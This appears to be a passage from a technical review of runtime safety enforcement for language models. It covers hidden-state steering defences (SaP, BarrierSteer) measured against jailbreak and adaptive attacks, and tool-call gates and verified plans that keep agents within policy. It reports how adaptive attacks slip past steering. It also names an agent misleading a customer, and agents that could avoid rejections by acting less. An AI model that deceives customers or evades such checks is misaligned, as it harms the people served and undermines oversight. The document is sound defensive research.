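Constraining a model in use requires a program that intervenes while the model generates text. Token masks can enforce a format this way, but they need a grammar, and no grammar describes harmful text. Two recent methods instead act on the hidden state, the list of numbers that a middle layer computes for each token (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, for example).

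In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) introduce SaP (Safety Polytope), a method that learns a safe region from examples. It collects hidden states from answers labelled safe or unsafe. A small layer turns each hidden state into a list of features, and training finds linear inequalities on these features. Safe examples should satisfy all of the inequalities, and each unsafe example should break at least one. If the model reaches a state outside the region, SaP searches for the closest state inside and continues from there.

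This resembles a projection layer, but the program runs only a few steps of a Lagrangian method, so the new state may still violate the inequalities. The features also pass through a ReLU, so the region may not be convex in the original hidden state.

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, using nine attack methods. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral with 8 billion, and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2 with 1.5 billion. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed nearly the same.

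The region was less accurate than these scores suggest. When Chen and colleagues refused every request that fell outside it instead of steering, Ministral's MMLU score dropped from 63.4% to 28.5%, so many ordinary exam questions must have fallen outside. Steering did little harm to the MMLU score, presumably because a small shift of the hidden state rarely changes a multiple-choice answer. Under attack, however, SaP often made Ministral write incoherent text. An incoherent answer counts as a failed attack, so incoherence may account for part of the improvement.

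*Barrier Steering*, from February 2026, replaces the flat boundaries with curved ones and the search with a formula. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train neural networks b that are positive for safe hidden states and negative for unsafe ones, and treat them as control barrier functions. They regard the change in the hidden state from one token to the next, hₜ − hₜ₋₁, as the system's movement. Whenever b is negative, their method, BarrierSteer, replaces this movement with the closest u that satisfies

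∇b(hₜ) · u + α · b(hₜ) ≥ 0

The new hidden state is hₜ₋₁ + u. The same logarithmic formula used in the robot-dog filter combines several barriers into one. A correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for SaP.

Tran and colleagues trained on 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and tested on 80 others. They also ran an adaptive attack, which optimizes its prompts against the defended model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

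| Model | Nine attacks: no defence | Nine attacks: SaP | Nine attacks: BarrierSteer | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: SaP | Adaptive: BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
| Ministral, 8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2, 1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 |

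BarrierSteer stopped nearly all attacks of the nine types that had supplied its training data. Its protection against the adaptive attack ranged from excellent to weak, and on Gemma the result varied by 23 percentage points between runs. SaP gave almost no protection against the adaptive attack. It also did worse against the ordinary attacks in these tests than in the original study on two of the three models that both teams tested. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues split their data by attack prompt, so the same harmful behaviour could appear in both training and testing.

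The loss of usefulness was mostly small. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 1 to 4 percentage points, and MMLU scores fell by less than 2. But Qwen2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, although Tran and colleagues describe performance as maintained. The score was also about 13% with SaP, two simpler steering methods, and BarrierSteer at a tenth of its normal strength, so the cause may be something in the test set-up that these methods share.

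The strength α controls a much steeper trade-off. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 24.8% to 2.7%. But it also raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused from 29% to 77%, and lowered its MMLU score from 55.7% to 37.8%.

Separately trained barriers could also be combined. Tran and colleagues trained a barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. A single barrier reduced Qwen2's rate of harmful answers from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. When they used linear boundaries instead of neural networks, the rate with all 14 was 2.9%.

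### Staying in the region is not the same as safe text

Tran and colleagues prove that a hidden state inside the combined region stays inside, and that a state outside moves towards it. The proof assumes that the barriers are smooth and that the hidden state follows the formula for at least one small step. In a real model, the next hidden state comes from a new pass through the network with a new token, so it can jump.

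The guarantee also allows a state outside the region to move back toward it slowly. At the default α of 0.01, the violation must shrink by only about 1% per token. At that rate, halving it takes about 69 tokens, which is enough for a harmful paragraph.

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would apply only to safety as the classifier has learned it. The training data have one label for each answer, and Tran and colleagues copy it to every token, so the harmless opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe. The networks learn a boundary that separates most of these examples. A harmful answer whose hidden states fall on the safe side triggers no correction, because the barrier condition holds throughout. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how well the learned barriers capture the intended property, and that it doesn't give a worst-case bound for the text.

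On Gemma, none of the nine ordinary attacks got past the method, but about half of the adaptive ones did. Tran and colleagues don't report whether the hidden states in the successful attacks stayed inside the region or left it and failed to return. The method would need a better boundary if they stayed inside, or stronger steering if they left.

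## Constraint enforcement for language-model agents

BarrierSteer has to learn its boundary from examples because nobody can write down a definition of harmful text. An agent's actions are easier to define. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It proposes a tool call, such as cancel_reservation with a reservation number, a program runs the call, and the model reads the result before proposing the next one. A tool call has a name and labelled arguments, so ordinary code can check it against a rule.

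Agents are also harder to constrain because many of the rules concern facts outside the model's output, such as the status of an order in a database or whether the customer has agreed to a change. Agents also take many steps, so small error rates compound. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, it completes 50 steps without a violation only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so about 95% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, though. An agent that misunderstands a rule tends to break it repeatedly, so the same number of violations is concentrated in fewer runs.

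### Blocking an action instead of correcting it

A QP layer moves a list of numbers to the closest feasible point. Tool calls are discrete, so there is no natural distance between cancelling a reservation and changing its date. A layer could still project a numerical argument, for example by reducing a proposed $80 refund to the $50 maximum. But the program would then pay an amount the agent had not chosen, perhaps after the agent had promised the customer $80. Constrained decoding can guarantee that a call has a valid format, but a well-formed call can still break a rule.

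The nearest counterpart to a built-in hard constraint is a tool-call gate, ordinary program code that checks each proposed call before it runs. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". The function doesn't call a language model or change any data. If it rejects a call, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason instead of a result. The gate therefore tests whether an action is in the feasible set, but the agent still has to find a feasible action itself.

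*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a typical way to combine rules. A gate allows a call only if at least one permission applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the checks run without error. Every allowed call provably satisfies the formal policy. This protects the real database only if every consequential call passes through the gate and the data the gate reads is accurate.

Developers also have to decide what happens when the gate's code crashes. LEANGUARD denies the call, while Reddy and colleagues allow it so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work. Their guarantee therefore does not hold when the code fails.

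A gate returns only yes or no, so no gradient passes through it, and developers usually add it after the agent has been trained. As with other corrections made after training, the agent may never learn to anticipate it. The agent can read the reason for a rejection and try something else in the same conversation, but its weights don't change, so it may propose the same forbidden call when serving the next customer.

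### A refund rule in code

Suppose a shop refunds only delivered orders, only to the original payment method, and never more than the customer has paid. The refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a payment method. The gate allows the call if

- order.status = "delivered",
- method = order.payment_method, and
- 0 < amount ≤ order.paid − order.refunded.

Order 1042 has arrived, the customer paid $80 by card, and the shop has already refunded $30. The agent makes three attempts in a row.

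| Proposed call | Refunded so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| refund(1042, $80, card) | $30 | Blocked: at most $50 remains |
| refund(1042, $50, card) | $30 | Allowed |
| refund(1042, $50, card) | $80 | Blocked: nothing remains |

The last two calls are identical, but the gate blocks the second because the first changed the record. A check on the text of the call alone could not tell them apart. The gate does not check whether $50 is the right amount, so a $50 refund passes even if only a $20 item was faulty.

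Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) expresses such rules as logical formulas over the list of past calls. One of its airline rules lets the agent cancel a reservation only after a check has confirmed that the customer has not yet flown any part of it. In the paper's example, the agent tries to cancel without the check, and the gate blocks the call and names the missing step. The agent then runs the check, which confirms that no part has been flown, and its second attempt goes through.

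### Gates compared with a policy in the prompt

The usual alternative is to put the policy in the agent's prompt and rely on the model to follow it. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that this reduces violations but leaves substantial errors. In the experiments below, the agents without a gate also had the policy in their prompt.

In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues tested gates on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. The airline's tools run any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without an error message. Four hand-written gates raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks solved in all five attempts rose from 8%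 to 26%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that run, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points.

Most of the improvement came from the 26 of 50 tasks in which a gate blocked something. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with a gate that reads the booking record handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without it succeeded at most once in 16.

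The experiment doesn't show that gates beat the best possible prompt, because Reddy and colleagues did not try repeating the four rules more forcefully. Some of the gain may come from the explanation that accompanies each rejection. The researchers also wrote the gates and tested them on the same tasks.

The gates varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage gate blocked 42, 40 of them wrongly. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the 12-point gain in success, but this is hard to reconcile with the drop of only 2 points when it was removed from a set of five gates.

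### Compiling the policy into a gate

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, automate the writing of gates. Their compiler, from October 2026, works in four steps:

1. A program splits the written policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It picks the conditions from a fixed list, for which a person has already written the code. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that a majority of the runs agree on.
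3. A program checks that each rule can work with the tools available, and repairs or discards those that can't.
4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the agent's statements. The table shows results with Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. "Violations" is the share of executed database changes that broke a rule.

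| Measure | Policy in the prompt | Policy in the prompt and gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, violations | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline, tasks solved | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Airline, solved in all five attempts | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Retail, violations | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Retail, tasks solved | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, which is a much better test than using the rules the gate enforces. The count still depends on how one interprets the policies, which require the customer's confirmation before a change. The table's figures are based on requiring a new confirmation for each change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rates drop to 36.8% and 13.6% without the gate, and to 2.6% and 5.3% with it. The change in the single-attempt success rate is within the margin of error in both domains.

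The same airline rules raised the success rate of a second model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, from 22.8% to 46.8%. With the rules, the agent succeeded in 117 of 250 attempts but made only 28 changes to the database, so it changed nothing in at least 89 of its successes. The correct outcome on many of these tasks is therefore to leave the database alone, and a gate that blocks changes will score well. The gain would probably be smaller in a job where most requests are legitimate.

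Yu and colleagues also compared the gate with a verifier, a second language model that reads the whole conversation and judges each proposed change. The agent solved 47.6% of airline tasks with the gate and 47.2% with the verifier. But the verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations and lengthened the average conversation by 74%, from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds, while a gate decision took 3 microseconds. With a smaller verifier that ran locally, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts fell to 16%, half the share with the gate.

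### Checking a whole plan in advance

A gate can block a bad step but can't make the agent take a necessary one. By the time it blocks a step, earlier steps may already have led to a dead end. Soteria, the November 2026 system by He and colleagues, therefore has the agent write a plan before acting, in the form of a small program whose steps call tools and branch on their results. An automatic program verifier checks that every call has valid arguments, that no branch gets stuck and that every path obeys the policy.

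For example, one plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if it was booked less than 24 hours ago. The verifier rejects this plan because no path checks whether the customer has already flown. The agent gets the error and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes, Soteria uses the best partly verified one. In either case, a gate checks every call, and if it blocks one, the plan shows the agent which steps remain.

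He et al. tested four models on τ²-bench and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and documents. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Airline: prompt | Airline: Soteria | Retail: prompt | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: prompt | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
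| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

With Soteria, no model broke any rule on any task, because the gate enforces the same 98 rules that the score counts. Even when rule violations are ignored, the models completed more airline and retail tasks with Soteria than with prompting alone. On Toolathlon, two of the models completed fewer tasks with Soteria. Opus, for instance, completed 30.2% with prompting alone, though often while breaking a rule, and 18.6% with Soteria.

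The plan and the gate help in different ways. Gemini succeeded on 32% of the airline tasks with an unverified plan, 38% after He and colleagues added verification and reusable sub-plans, and 62% after they added the gate. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 44%, 50% and 60%. So verification alone helped fairly little. But on the retail tasks, Opus with only a prompt made the required change in just 57% of the cases that needed one, and it transferred the customer to a human in 23 tasks. With a plan to follow, it made the change every time, because the plan gave it guidance that a gate doesn't provide.

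Soteria's margin over simpler methods is also less certain than it appears in the main results. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and three planning attempts instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% on the airline tasks. AgentSpec, a rule-based gate that doesn't use plans, averaged 48.0%, and the two confidence intervals overlap. Prompting alone averaged 35.2%.

### Tuning the prompt with multipliers

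A fairer test of prompting would use a prompt that someone had optimized for compliance. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, do this with Lagrange multipliers. One language model repeatedly rewrites the agent's prompt, and the method ranks the versions by

average task score − Σ λᵢ · (average cost i − limit i)

where the costs measure such things as excessive tool use, unnecessary handovers and policy violations. The method updates the multipliers λᵢ from the costs of the best prompts in each round. The rewriting model also sees them, so it knows which limits need the most attention.

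On three τ²-bench domains with two models each, a version of this method met every limit in all six combinations. Rival methods that used fixed weights, or a ranking without weights, each did so in at most one. The result is useful to anyone who can't retrain the model. However, the limits apply to averages on a test set, and Dong and colleagues say the method doesn't replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions. They did not compare it with a gate, so it is still unclear how much of a gate's benefit a well-tuned prompt could provide.

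### Mistakes in the rules and blocked work

Someone has to turn the policy into rules, and every kind of wrong constraint can appear in the process. He and colleagues needed a few hours per benchmark, even with a language model producing the first draft. While auditing their results, they corrected rules that they had encoded wrongly and added missing ones. Their perfect score is therefore relative to the corrected rules. In a test by Reddy and colleagues on eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, mostly because a coding mistake blocked corrected retries. (The retail tools already enforce many of their own rules, so the gates had little to add.)

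NOMOS gives the most detailed account of the faults in rules written by a language model. Given the instruction to authenticate the customer first, the model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The compiler repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for retail because of structural faults like this. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate run, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

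These checks can't show whether a workable rule has the intended meaning. In a telecom test, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills that should get them. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations through the gate, which would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

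Another error survived in one compiled rule. The airline policy states that customers can't modify basic economy flights, but a separate clause lets them change cabin if the flights stay the same. The rule blocked both. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used for scoring contained the same mistake, so they counted permitted upgrades as violations. A second review of the refusals, with another language model as judge, revealed the error.

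Wrong refusals compound over a long task, just as violations do. If a gate wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls, independently, about 40% of 50-call tasks will have at least one call wrongly blocked. Agents sometimes recover, but in one airline task the agent kept running into the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

Even rules that work as intended can interfere with legitimate work. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes a small test in which a gate blocked an average of 4.6 calls per ordinary episode, although none of these episodes would have broken the policy. Yu and colleagues tried a rule that lets an agent write only to people, channels and links that the user has named. On ordinary messaging tasks, where the agent often has to act on something it has just read, success fell from 90.5% to 14.3%.

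Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, warn that developers may respond to overly strict rules by disabling protection. Their own results illustrate the risk. They compiled a medical-records policy into a gate and replayed recorded runs through it. In one set of ordinary tasks, the gate blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. They present this as evidence of broad coverage, but a gate that blocked almost every change would score just as well, and the agent in a replay cannot ask for a missing confirmation and try again.

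### Rules that need a history

A rule such as "no deletion without prior approval" works only if the system records approvals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applies five such rules to existing logs of agent runs, using a monitor for temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. Without recorded approvals, the rule reduces to "no deletion", and the monitor can only flag types of action.

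As a result, it raised an alarm in 36 of 123 ordinary runs, or 29%. In banking, where legitimate tasks often involve payments, the figure was 79%. Kekatos and colleagues attribute these alarms to the logs rather than the logic, and they propose twelve fields that an agent's log should record.

The rule language can impose a similar limit. Mondl and colleagues used Cedar, a language for access rules that evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones. Rules about the order of actions are therefore hard to express in Cedar unless another program supplies the history, whereas Soteria's formulas can express them directly.

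### Requirements that no predicate captures

A policy might also prohibit an agent from misleading customers. Suppose the agent tells the owner of order 1042 that no refund is possible, although $50 can still be refunded. The agent makes no tool call, so the gate has nothing to block. Yu and colleagues and Mondl and colleagues both exclude what an agent says from their gates' scope.

A developer could check parts of the requirement, for example by comparing any refund amount in a message with the order record. But an agent can also mislead a customer by leaving out an option or answering a slightly different question. Whether it has done so depends on what the customer knows and will conclude, which the database doesn't record.

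*What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical paper from July 2026, distinguishes constraints by their predicates, the properties they check. It explains that code can decide some properties from the data in a call, but a property like "contains personal information" needs a judge that can make mistakes. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two approaches. Code first checks the facts it can establish from tool results. A decision model, which acts as a learned constraint, then judges the remaining questions and approves an action only if its estimated probability is high enough.

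### Whether enforcement can scale

The gate itself adds little running time. It takes 3 microseconds per decision, so even a thousand times as many rules would take far less time than one call to a language model. The indirect overhead is larger. In a controlled experiment in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification*, enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. Soteria adds still more overhead in conversations, because the agent writes a new plan at each turn. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents instead of 3.1. On Toolathlon, where one plan serves the whole task, Soteria cost less than prompting alone with all four models because the agents wasted fewer steps.

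Enforcing every rule in code is difficult. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classifies 74% of the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks as enforceable by code, often just by validating a tool's arguments. It also suggests leaving some enforced rules in the prompt so that the agent can act correctly the first time instead of having its action blocked.

In practice, coverage can be much lower than is possible. Mondl and colleagues report that an earlier team had hand-coded only 23 of the 88 rules in the medical policy. Compilers reduce the hand-coding but miss clauses without anyone noticing. NOMOS produced candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fell under two clauses for which NOMOS had no rule. The percentage of rules covered can also be misleading,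 because the uncovered rules may matter most.

Bringing enforcement into training is the least developed of the three. Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the gate, so developers can leave the gate in place while the agent trains. This is already routine outside language models. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that removes unsafe moves from an agent's options at every training step. In a grid world with lava, an agent trained without this protection learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule. A grid world offers only a few moves, but the arguments of a tool call can take too many values to list, so a gate can only check a call after the agent proposes it.

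In *SiLR* (2026), language-model agents control a power grid, and the program that decides whether to admit an action also supplies a reward for each step in training. The agent thus learns from a soft signal and faces a hard check in use, much as Aebersold and colleagues combined penalties with projection. An agent can avoid rejections by proposing fewer actions as well as by proposing better ones, so such a reward needs careful design. The robot-dog experiments suggest measuring what the agent has learned by switching off the check in a simulation after training and counting both the violations the agent attempts and the tasks it completes.
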